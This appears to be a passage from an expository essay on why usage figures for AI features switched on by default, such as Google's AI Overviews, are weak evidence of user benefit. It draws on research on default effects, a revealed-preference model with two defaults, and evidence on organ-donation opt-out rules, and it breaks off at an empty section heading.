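# Default settings and what AI usage numbers show about benefit to users

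## Defaults, usage figures and benefit

A default is what a person gets by taking no action. Many people first meet an AI assistant as a default, because a company has switched it on inside software they already use, installed it on a device before sale, or added it to a subscription they already pay for. The company then publishes a usage figure, which can be any count of use, from monthly users to accepted suggestions. A large usage figure is not enough on its own to show that the product benefits people.

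Google's AI Overviews, for example, are summaries that its Gemini models write and that Google places at or near the top of its search results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). When Google extended them to all Search users in the United States, 9to5Google reported that nobody could turn them off. A writer for Android Authority had earlier put off disabling the feature because the summaries had become easy to ignore. The writer eventually disabled it in Google's experimental settings, but later found the summaries back with no way to opt out. The title of Chow's (2026) article for Time, *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, describes this process well enough. Any monthly count of people who see a summary includes the Android Authority writer. Google put the number of monthly users at more than 2.5 billion in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI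 Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

One journalist's annoyance is little evidence about other users, many of whom presumably read the summaries and save some clicking. But the usage count would look the same whether the summaries helped people or annoyed them.

### Three kinds of default in AI products

People search Google for the same reasons as before, and an AI summary automatically appears above the results whenever Google's system rates it as likely to help. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes the summaries as a core feature that users cannot turn off. Users can choose a filter that shows only web links, but only after running a search, when the summary may already have appeared. The filter does not carry over to the next search.

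A preinstalled assistant, by contrast, does nothing until someone invokes it, perhaps with a key on the keyboard or an icon in a toolbar. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, which answers a search with generated prose and takes follow-up questions, has its own tab beside Images and Videos. The maker decides where the button goes, and people press a prominent button more often, sometimes by accident. Still, a person with no interest in the assistant can ignore the button for years and never be counted in the usage figures.

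Bundling can lead a firm to buy an AI assistant it didn't seek out. When the firm renews its email and office software, it may find that the subscription now includes an assistant, sometimes at a higher price. Every employee with a licence then has access, whether or not anyone at the firm wanted the assistant or ever opens it.

Usage figures are most distorted when a feature runs automatically, because the maker's own software triggers the event that the maker counts. If Google showed summaries on twice as many queries, more people would see at least one in a month, and the number of monthly users would rise even if what people wanted had not changed. The count includes people who read the summary closely, people who scroll past it and people who resent it. The only sure way to avoid being counted is to stop using Google Search, and few people would give up a whole search engine to avoid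 one feature. Counts of people who must open an assistant themselves avoid this problem, or at least have less of it. Bundling can greatly inflate the number of paid seats while leaving the count of people who open the assistant fairly accurate.

### What the common usage figures count

Companies use a handful of measures, and each one counts a different event.

| Usage figure | Event or ratio | How it can rise without more benefit |
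|---|---|---|
| Monthly or daily users | People, accounts or devices with at least one qualifying event in the month or day | The feature starts to run by itself |
| Queries per user | Requests sent, divided by users | People ask again because the first answer was bad |
| Paid seats | Licences that a customer has bought | The seller adds the product to a bundle |
| Retention | Share of users who come back after a given time | People come back for the software around the feature |
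| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions that people accept, such as proposed lines of code | People accept a suggestion and then rewrite it |

A usage figure depends heavily on the "qualifying event" in the top row, which the company defines. It could be opening an app, sending a message or having an output on the screen. Two products with a hundred million monthly users each may be used very differently if one company counts people who send a message and the other counts people who are shown an output.

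The default also affects the ratios, though less obviously. When a company switches a feature on for everybody, many of the new users have little interest in it, so queries per user may fall even as the number of users jumps. Retention loses most of its meaning for a feature that runs by itself. People who return to a search engine also return to its automatic summary, so the figure measures loyalty to the search engine. Acceptance rate is more informative, because even when a code editor displays suggestions unasked, the programmer has to press a key to take one. That gives some information about what the programmer thought of the suggestion at that moment.

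### What benefit means and how to measure it

Benefit is how much better off a person is with the product than without it, judged by outcomes or by their own informed judgement. Someone who reads a search summary would otherwise have opened a page or two, so the benefit is the difference between the two, which could be a minute saved or a loss if the summary was wrong. Usage figures don't measure this difference because they record only what happened with the product in place.

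One way to measure benefit is to compare outcomes, such as task time, errors or later exam results, between people who have the product and similar people who do not. Randomly assigning who gets the product makes the comparison trustworthy. But researchers have to choose the outcome in advance, and they may choose badly. A student who finishes homework faster may learn less from it, and a chatbot that people use for amusement has no obvious outcome to measure.

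Another approach is to ask people to judge the product after they have spent time both with and without it and learned how often it was wrong. A satisfaction rating given straight after an answer is a poor substitute, because a fluent but wrong answer pleases people until they discover the mistake.

Economists often prefer to ask how much money a person would need to give up the product for a week or a month, and they carry out some of the offers so that people have a reason to answer truthfully. This puts very different products on one scale. But the amount depends on how much money the person has, and people tend to ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A default that gave them the product can therefore raise the amount that is supposed to measure its value. Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same person, who might ask for a lot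 of money to give up an app but, on reflection, call it a waste of time.

### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists have several explanations for why people stick with defaults, and these have different implications for whether users benefit. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses three: ease, endorsement and endowment. Inattention deserves separate treatment here because a person who never considers a choice has not weighed its drawbacks.

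People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, and a designer can make it take more. Chile at one point let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and then began to require a notarised statement. When someone keeps a default for this reason, it shows that they would gain too little from switching to justify the effort. This is some evidence that the product at least does them no great harm if switching is easy, but the evidence is weak if switching takes a lot of effort.

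Inattention means not considering the choice at all, so the default stays in place whatever the person prefers. Use that continues through inattention is therefore no evidence of preference, however long it lasts.

Endorsement means that people read a default as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it had a reason. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person setting them. Following the recommendation can be sensible, because a software company knows more about a new feature than most of its customers do. Whether the customer benefits depends on whether the company chose the setting for the customer's sake or its own.

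Endowment means that people compare alternatives with what they already have, and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, arbitrarily labelling a policy the status quo made it more attractive. This effect makes benefit hard to infer, because a person sincerely values the option they have but might have valued the alternative just as much if it had come first.

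### How strong default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-in arrangement, where people must act to get something, with an opt-out arrangement, where they must act to avoid it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which means the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out arrangement raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. If 40 people in 100 would switch a feature on themselves, an effect of that size would mean about 67 in 100 had it on when it was on by default.

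Effects varied very widely around the average. Forty-six of the datasets showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the opt-out arrangement significantly lowered uptake. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the studies. Effects were larger for consumer decisions and where independent raters thought the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. They seemed smaller for environmental decisions.

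Ratings of how easy it was to opt out made no detectable difference, but this should not reassure anyone about software, because the studies hardly varied that difficulty, whereas a software company can hide a switch or remove it. The literature search also ended in May 2017, before the present generation of AI assistants existed. The analysis excluded comparisons with active choice, in which there is no default and people must pick an option to continue. The 27-point figure is therefore the difference between results under two defaults, and does not show which result is further from what people would choose unprompted.

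Publication bias could have inflated the average, because researchers and journals tend to publish striking results rather than weak ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that estimates missing studies from gaps in the pattern of results. The method added eight studies and raised the average to 0.80, which suggests that publication bias had, if anything, lowered it. They warn that a related test is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

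Research on nudges in general has held up less well. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and defaults are one type. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, drew on more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, with 0.62 for defaults. They acknowledged some publication bias, and the overall average fell to 0.31 when they assumed a moderate amount of it. Two teams then reanalysed the data and got much lower averages. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got 0.04. They later explained in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that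 "no evidence" meant the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, their estimate was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was again inconclusive.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoided the problem by using the full records of two teams that run nudge trials for American governments. Across 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a sample of journal articles.

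It is hard to say how much of this carries over to defaults. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism. DellaVigna and Linos left the one trial with default changes out of their main analysis and remark that such changes tend to have larger effects. But both teams cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an effect size of 0.58 for defaults, from only 14 observations, with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses in which structural nudges had the highest average effect size, 0.40, though it was not reliably higher than that of the other types.

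The corrections have critics too. In *Meaningless Means #1*, on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) object to averaging things as different as a rearranged vegetarian menu and a bigger helping of pasta, with or without a correction. They add that researchers may not study defaults because everyone already knows they work, which would bias the published record downwards. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, models with that assumption imply many unpublished negative ones. In the same models, effects in the expected direction still average between 0.26 and 0.44.

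The objection to the near-zero averages seems right, at least for defaults, because an average over every sort of nudge is a poor reason to doubt an effect found in dozens of direct comparisons. The 27-point figure deserves less confidence. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies did. A default can plausibly account for a large part of a given AI product's usage figure, but nobody can work out how large from the average of experiments on other things.

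Usage may still be good evidence of benefit. People who open an assistant week after week, when they could easily switch to a rival, have had time to learn how useful it is to them, and most of them probably get something from it. A default can even help people by introducing them to a useful product they would never have looked for. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites a finding that the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option, which would mean that the product suits many of the users a default brings in. But the usage total also includes people who never noticed the feature and people who could not find the switch. Of a company's 100 million users, 90 million might have turned the feature on themselves and 10 million might not, or the reverse. Distinguishing these cases requires observing what the same people, or people like them, do under a different default.

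## What a choice made under a default can reveal

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. For AI assistants the argument is fairly strong, because people can easily switch to a rival and because it takes time to write questions and to read and check the answers. Someone who got nothing for that time would presumably stop after a few weeks. Users also know things that an outside evaluator does not, such as what they were trying to do and how else they could have done it.

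Other ways of judging welfare have problems too. The Stanford economist Bernheim sees serious conceptual difficulties in treating welfare as well-being, whether researchers infer well-being from choices or measure it directly. If welfare is instead defined by choice, anyone who says a daily user's choice is a mistake needs a good reason.

Usage is the strongest evidence of benefit when people open an assistant unprompted, because the assistant would have stayed closed if they had done nothing. Even then, they may have had no preference for that assistant and used it because it came with the laptop. Usage is much weaker evidence for a feature that stays on until someone turns it off, because some people may have kept it without choosing to.

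### A model with two defaults

Suppose a share i of people are inattentive and keep whatever setting they start with. The rest, called consistent choosers, turn the feature on or off as they prefer, so they end up with the same setting under either default. A company gives the feature to one randomly chosen group switched on and to another switched off, and later measures the share of each group that has it on. This share is E1 in the group that started with the feature on and E0 in the group that started with it off.

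When the feature starts on, the people who have it are the inattentive and the consistent choosers who want it. When it starts off, only the consistent choosers who want it have it. The difference between the two groups is the inattentive share:

E1 − E0 = i

The consistent choosers who do not want the feature are the people who turn it off when it starts on, a share of 1 − E1. So among consistent choosers, the share who want it is:

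E0 / (E0 + 1 − E1)

Suppose 96% of people have the feature when it is on by default and 20% have it when it is off by default. Then 76% are inattentive. The other 24% are consistent choosers, made up of the 20% who turn the feature on and the 4% who turn it off, so 83% of consistent choosers want it. Now suppose only 5% have the feature when it is off by default. Then 91% are inattentive, and the 5% who turn the feature on make up 56% of consistent choosers. A company that had only ever shipped the feature switched on would report 96% in both cases. Based on that number alone, the share of consistent choosers who want the feature could be anything from zero to 96%.

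| On, when on by default (E1) | On, when off by default (E0) | Inattentive (i) | Consistent choosers who want it | Possible share of all people who want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 20% | 76% | 83% | 20% to 96% |
| 96% | 5% | 91% | 56% | 5% to 96% |
| 84% | 80% | 4% | 83% | 80% to 84% |

The range in the last column is wide when many people are inattentive, because they never chose. If 96% have the feature when it is on by default and 20% when it is off, the share of people who would want it on reflection could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the inattentive would, to 96%, if all of them would. The usage figure for a feature that is on by default is therefore the top of the range, and it matches the share who want the feature only if every inattentive person wants it. When 84% have the feature under one default and 80% under the other, the usage figure is a good guide to how many people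 want it.

### Staying is weaker evidence than switching

Suppose 76% of people are inattentive, and assume for now that those who want the feature are no more attentive than those who don't. If the feature starts on, everybody who wants it keeps it, and so do 76% of those who don't. Someone who wants the feature is therefore only 1/0.76, or about 1.3, times as likely to keep it as someone who doesn't. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a person wanted the feature should raise that to about 57% on learning that the person had kept it.

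Switching away from a default is much more informative than staying with it. If the feature starts off, 24% of the people who want it turn it on, and in the model nobody else does. Real people make mistakes, so suppose 1% of those who don't want the feature turn it on by accident. Turning it on is then 24 times as likely for someone who wants it, and an observer who began at even odds should now be 96% confident that the person wants it. Turning off a feature that started on is equally good evidence that a person doesn't want it. An opt-out rate of 4% doesn't show near-universal approval, because if only 24% of people made a choice, one in six of them rejected the feature.

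Keeping a default feature becomes better evidence over time that people want it if they keep getting new occasions to think about it. If a new random 24% of people paid attention each month, only about 4% of those who didn't want the feature would still have it after a year. If the same 76% never paid attention, everyone in that group would still have it, whether or not they wanted it.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, estimated how often people reconsider ten large American subscription services. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels. But when the customer's payment card expires or is lost, the subscription typically ends unless the customer enters new details. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by about 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. In a model that attributes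 the difference to inattention, subscribers have an average 18% chance of considering the subscription in a given month, ranging from 4.5% to 50% across the services. At 18%, someone who stopped wanting a service a year ago would have about a 9% chance of still paying for it. At 4.5%, the chance would be about 58%.

These people were paying every month, so even payment is imperfect evidence that a customer still values a product. But many subscribers did enter their new card details, which is good evidence that they wanted the service. A model in which people stay because cancelling is a nuisance fits the data nearly as well as one based on inattention, though Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more.

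### Whether people leave when staying costs them more

Which explanation is right matters because people who stay to avoid the nuisance of leaving will still leave if the product gets bad enough, while people who aren't paying attention could keep it however bad it gets.

In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (2023), Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues tested this on low-income Americans with subsidised drug insurance under Medicare, the federal health programme that mainly covers people over 65. The free plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. When a person's plan stops being free, the government by default moves that person to a randomly chosen free plan. Some people land in a plan that covers all the drugs they take, and others in one with large gaps. All of them can change plans at the start of any month.

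When the government moved people to a plan in the worst-fitting fifth, they cut their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for people moved to other plans. People who got their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people who got their best-fitting one. Fewer than 10% ever opted out, even in groups whose drug consumption fell by as much as 30%. So people whose plan fit them well were at most about 1.1 times as likely to keep it as people whose plan fit them badly.

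Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also compared plans priced just below the government's subsidy with plans priced just above it. Almost nobody switched when the price was just below the subsidy and the default was to stay. When the price was just above it, the default was to move, and 97% of people switched, although keeping the old plan could cost as little as $2 a month. Years of membership in the old plan were therefore a poor sign of loyalty to it.

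The nuisance of choosing could still explain these results if it were enormous for most people and trivial for the rest. In that case, nearly everyone would choose either every time or never, and only about 4% of people who faced the decision repeatedly would sometimes choose and sometimes not. The observed share was 26.5%.

The ratio of 1.1 probably doesn't carry over to software. Drug insurance is unusually easy to forget, while an AI summary appears every day and regularly reminds anyone it annoys that it is there. Laboratory and survey experiments have also found that people pay much more attention when more is at stake, as Brot-Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. But the Medicare results are still a serious problem for the general claim that people leave when a product serves them badly.

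### The assumptions behind the formula

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, derived the formula above without requiring inattention to be the cause. A framing effect is a change in people's choices that comes from something irrelevant to what they want, such as which option is the default or which comes first in a list. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

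- A person's preference between the options does not depend on which one is the default.
- Which default people face is unrelated to what they would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option.
- If a default changes a person's choice, it moves the person towards the default and never away from it.

Their main example is a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose that 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out. Then 40% would allow it under either default and 35% would refuse under either. These 75% are consistent choosers, and about 53% of them want to allow it. The other 25% choose differently depending on the default, so the share of all customers who want to allow it lies between 40% and 65%.

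The last assumption fails if some customers distrust the company so much that they reject whatever it has preselected. The formula wrongly counts these people as consistent choosers, half as wanting the feature and half as not wanting it, which pulls its answer towards 50%. If the answer is above 50%, the true figure is therefore at least that high. The range for the whole population also gets much wider. With 96% and 20%, anything from 16% to 100% of people might want the feature. Most people might even choose an option under both defaults when most people prefer the other one. If 60% have a feature when it starts off and 70% when it starts on, as few as 30% might want it.

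The third assumption is the most doubtful for AI assistants. A person who overestimates how accurate an assistant is may turn it on under either default, and the formula then counts that person as wanting it. Goldin and Reck point out that their method removes only the distortion caused by the default. Other mistakes remain, so a product can be popular among consistent choosers even if they are wrong about its benefit.

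Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the people who did not choose by changing how easy it is to choose, for example by simplifying the privacy controls. In an invented extension of their example, this changes the shares who allow data use under the two defaults from 40% and 65% to 45% and 50%. Consistent choosers rise from 75% to 95% of customers. Only a quarter of the 20% who have started to choose want to allow data use, so the share who allow it among all consistent choosers falls from 53% to 47%, and most of them now refuse. A software company could try the same thing by moving an off switch from a settings menu to the feature itself.

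### When one person's choices conflict

An inattentive person has the feature if it is on by default and goes without it if it is off by default. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a way to judge welfare when choices conflict like this. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel would call the default an ancillary condition, which is a circumstance that may affect the choice but doesn't affect how good each option is for the person.

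By this rule, a consistent chooser who wants the feature is better off with it. The inattentive person chooses each option under one of the defaults, so neither ranks above the other. If the person always chooses something and the situations under study include every finite set of options, a series of improvements under this rule cannot end back where it began. Those are the only two assumptions required. Any rule that ranks more options than this one must sometimes contradict the person's choices.

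In the example with 96% and 20%, the rule leaves 76% of people without a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an evaluator discard choices that people made without understanding their options, whether through inattention, forgetting or a bad forecast. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit by a car. Similarly, someone who never knew that a feature had an off switch did not choose to keep it on. If that person later finds the switch and turns the feature off, the evaluator would count the later choice.

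Evaluators who discard a person's choice need evidence that the person misunderstood it, such as a simple test of what the person knew. Otherwise they could discard any choice they disliked. If someone has never knowingly faced the choice, discarding the default leaves evaluators with no choice to use as evidence. Asking the person to choose actively would provide one.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that ordinary revealed preference is approximately right when a person's inconsistencies are small, meaning that every choice is close to the one a fully consistent person would make. This gives more support to treating usage figures as evidence of benefit when a default only moves someone between two nearly identical settings than when it determines whether the person has the feature at all.

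### Where the two-default model fails

The ratio of 1.3 for staying depended on the assumption that attention is unrelated to preference. Goldin and Reck found signs of a link between the two when they applied their method to an American company's pension plan. About 49% of employees joined when they had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out, so 63% were consistent choosers, and 78% of those wanted to join. In groups with more consistent choosers, a larger share of those choosers wanted to join. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned under $20,000, and their consistent choosers were about 41 points more likely to want to join than those in the lower-paid group.

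If attention and preference were unrelated, 78% of the other employees would also want to join. Adjusting for pay, age, sex and race lowered that estimate to 71%. A model in which people make the effort to choose only when enough is at stake for them lowered it to 56%. The Medicare results are compatible with this because they show that giving similar people a worse plan barely made them more attentive, whereas the pension data compare different sorts of people.

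A software company can create a link of this kind itself by making a feature easier to turn on than to turn off. Suppose that half of all people want the feature. When it starts off, 40% of the people who want it turn it on. When it starts on, only 8% of the people who don't want it turn it off. The share of all people with the feature on is then 96% when it starts on and 20% when it starts off. The formula gives 83%, which is correct for consistent choosers but well above the 50% of all people who want the feature. If there is no off switch, as with Google's AI Overviews, E1 is 100%, and the formula gives 100% for any feature that at least one person would turn on.

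Another problem is that some people read a default as a recommendation, as *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006) found in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered study of 602 Americans, repeated and extended that work. The two-default model includes people who consider a choice and follow the advice in i, although they are not inattentive. Their preference also depends on the default, contrary to the first of Goldin and Reck's assumptions. If they keep the feature, that mostly shows that they trust the company.

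In some settings, people's choices may have little to do with seeing the default as advice. Goldin and Reck note that employees whom the pension company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to its default rate, though they might have if they had seen the rate as a recommendation.

The model also allows only two options. With more, one default can move people in opposite directions. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) found that defaults raised or lowered average retirement savings depending on what people would have chosen without a default. Similarly, if an assistant had several levels of activity, a middle default could lead some users to use it less than they wanted and others more, and total usage might hardly change.

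A default can change what people want. *Default pull* describes an experiment by Korobkin in which law students advised clients in hypothetical contract negotiations, and the default terms affected which terms the students preferred. Using an AI assistant can also change people's preferences, because it is an experience good, a product whose quality people learn only by using it.

If people come to like a feature by using it, the formula can underestimate how many would want it. Suppose again that 76% of people are inattentive. The other 24% are attentive, and they include 10% of all people who want the feature before trying it, rising to 20% after a month's use. Then 96% would have the feature when it starts on and 10% when it starts off. The formula would give 86% for inattention and 71% for the share of consistent choosers who want the feature, but 83% of attentive people want it after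 using it. The people who began with the feature are better judges of it here, which is probably the best argument for turning a new feature on by default. If a feature sounds good but disappoints, the estimate would be too high, at least until the people who had turned it on got round to turning it off. To separate learning from inattention, researchers have to get people to try the option they don't already have.

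## Organ donation defaults and actual donations

Every country that transplants organs from people who have died needs a rule for those who never stated a wish. An opt-out rule, also called presumed consent, treats them as donors, while an opt-in rule does not. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates under the two rules in eleven European countries. Consent averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries, as Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) recount in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria. The highest opt-in rate was 27.5%, in the Netherlands, where the government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register.

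However, the two averages measure different things. The 15% are people who signed up, while the 98% are everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it.

Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. In the group told they would not be donors unless they changed their status (opt-in), 42% agreed to donate. The share was 82% in the group told they would be donors unless they changed their status (opt-out), and 79% in a third group that had to choose without a default. Changing status took one click, so the effort of switching explains little of the gap.

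Without the third group, nobody could tell whether the opt-in default lowered consent or the opt-out default raised it. The two-default model would only place the share who want to donate between 42% and 82%. If 79% of people choose to donate when they have to decide, nearly everyone who merely followed the default would have said yes if asked. An opt-in figure can therefore greatly understate how many people are willing. In this experiment, the opt-out figure, which corresponds to the usage figure for a feature that is on by default, was close to the share who were willing.

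But the 79% came from only 46 people, who were answering a hypothetical question. Kessler and Roth (2025) tested the same idea with real registrations in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry so 1,043 residents could change their actual status. Some saw a box to tick if they wanted a change, and others had to answer yes or no. Among the 377 who began unregistered, those who had to answer yes or no registered 2 to 4 percentage points less often, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three states had also switched between the two kinds of question on their driving licence forms, and the pooled effect was close to zero.

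Kessler and Roth did not test an opt-out default, because American law requires donors to say yes. They found that 27% of unregistered participants signed up when asked again, while fewer than 1% of registered participants left the register. So the opt-in register understated willingness to donate, but removing the default did not correct this. Some participants may have signed up because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

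### From recorded consent to a transplant

Recorded consent has no effect until the person dies, and few deaths allow donation. Kessler and Roth cite estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 suitable deaths a year in the United States, about 1.5% of all deaths, but the country averaged only 7,228 deceased donors a year over the same period. Hospital staff have to recognise a possible donor in time and check that the organs are medically suitable. Someone then has to ask the family about donation. If the family agrees, surgeons recover the organs and a transplant service matches them to patients.

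Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, report that families nearly always make the final decision on donation, officially or unofficially. Austria is an exception, because doctors there recover organs without consulting relatives unless the dead person had opted out. In most countries, changing the default changes only the first record, not the later steps.

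It can also make that record less useful to the family, since keeping a default reveals less about a person's wishes than signing up does. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people acting as relatives treated presumed consent as a weaker and more ambiguous sign of those wishes than explicit consent.

In July 2020, the Netherlands began to record an organ donation decision for every adult, entering "no objection" for people who did not respond. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the register doubled from 7 million to 14 million people. By January 2026, 34% had said yes and another 24% had a "no objection" entry, so 58% had a record that permitted donation. Yet the share of potential donors for whom consent was obtained rose only from 33.8% in 2017–2019 to 35.8% in 2022–2025, which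 was not a statistically significant change.

Two main factors limited donations under the new Dutch system. Families refused in more than half of the cases where the record said only "no objection". The system also prompted many people to register a refusal, and the share of potential donors with a registered "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The number of Dutch donors still rose to a record 360 in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues attribute part of this to donation after euthanasia and better ways of preserving organs.

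England has presumed consent to organ donation since May 2020, without requiring anyone to register. The share of families who agreed when asked fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and fewer than half agreed when consent was only presumed. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. The law may not have caused these declines, because it took effect during the COVID-19 pandemic and public opinion of the health service worsened sharply in the following years. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that presumed consent probably did not cause the fall in family agreement.

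### What happened when countries switched

Dallacker and colleagues studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, all of which moved from opt-in to opt-out. They modeled the odds that a member of the population became a deceased donor in a given year, and tested whether those odds changed once the new rule was in force. Their model included a separate starting level and trend for each country. The trends matter because donation was already growing by about 2.7% a year on average, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have included that growth in the estimated effect of the new default.

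The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with a 95% interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Dallacker and colleagues used Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible effects and update it with the data. The data were roughly 160 times as likely under a model in which the switch had no effect as under one in which it had an effect. That ratio depends partly on the starting range, but halving or doubling the range did not change the conclusion. Donation also did not start to grow faster after the switch, as it might have if hospitals and families needed time to adjust.

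Dallacker and colleagues analyzed only five countries. They began with 39 that presumed consent, but 24 of those had changed their rule before 1995, when reliable international records were scarce. Their model also estimates one average effect across the five countries, so a real gain in one could cancel out a loss in another. It has no comparison group of countries that kept the opt-in rule, so it uses each country's earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the switch.

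Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to an opt-out rule between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in rule throughout. They took the change in donors after a country switched and subtracted the change over the same years in countries that did not. The difference is the effect of the switch if, after adjustment for national income and road deaths, donor trends in the two groups would otherwise have been parallel.

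Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people a year, or 7%, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.70 to 3.12). Living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29% (95% interval −8.63 to −0.55). Total donors fell by 3.38 per million, which was also not statistically significant. A deceased donor can supply two kidneys, so the effect on transplants is smaller than the fall in total donors suggests. However, patients do better with a kidney from a living donor.

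| Country and date of switch | Change in deceased donors per million | Change in living donors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2005 | −0.7 | −3.8 |
| Argentina, 2005 | +5.2 | −4.9 |
| Wales, 2015 | +4.9 | −3.6 |
| England, 2020 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Netherlands, 2020 | +1.6 | −2.2 |
| Scotland, 2021 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| Average | +1.2 | −4.6 |

The gains in deceased donors in Argentina and Wales were statistically significant, as was the loss in England. Living donors fell in all six countries, but the fall was statistically significant individually only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland, which all switched during the pandemic. The comparison countries also went through the pandemic, and leaving out the years from 2020 onwards gave results in the same direction, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

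Güntürkün and colleagues suspected that people become less willing to donate while alive after a switch to an opt-out rule because they think the rule has ended the organ shortage. In one experiment, 1,721 Germans and Austrians imagined a country with an opt-in or an opt-out rule, where either 15% or 85% of people were registered donors. Under the opt-out rule, people were about 0.2 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, to give a kidney or part of their liver to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. The gap was clearest when 85% were registered. The rule made no difference to their willingness to give to close family.

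In another experiment, with 1,582 Germans, those who had read about the shortage were less likely to think the organ supply was sufficient and more willing to donate to a stranger. In a final experiment, researchers told some of 1,225 Swiss participants that an opt-out rule would not solve the shortage. This made them less confident in the supply, but they were about as willing to donate, by their own account, as the other groups.

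The experiments make the explanation plausible, but it probably accounts for only part of the fall in living donors. Güntürkün and colleagues note that altruistic donations made up about 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–2020. If that share is typical, even losing all of them would not produce the 29% drop.

### Evidence that opt-out rules raise donation

Most older research suggests the opposite. Steffel and colleagues reviewed 14 studies that compared countries and found that donation was, on average, about 30% higher where the law presumed consent. Eight of these studies adjusted for differences such as wealth, religion or causes of death and still found deceased donation 13% to 57% higher. One of the largest, by Shepherd, O’Carroll and Ferguson (2014), covered 48 countries over 13 years. It found 43% more deceased donation in the opt-out countries and 26% more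 kidney transplants from living and deceased donors combined, so any loss of living donors did not cancel out the gain.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations and found a difference of 16% between opt-in and opt-out countries. That difference could save many lives, but it is much smaller than the difference in consent rates, which were more than six times as high in opt-out countries.

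Several countries saw large increases in donations after they switched to an opt-out default. Kidney donations roughly doubled in Belgium after its 1986 law and rose more than sixfold in Singapore after 1987. The studies reporting these increases did not adjust for other changes at the time. Chile's donation rate fell by 29% in the two years after it switched.

### Why the studies disagree

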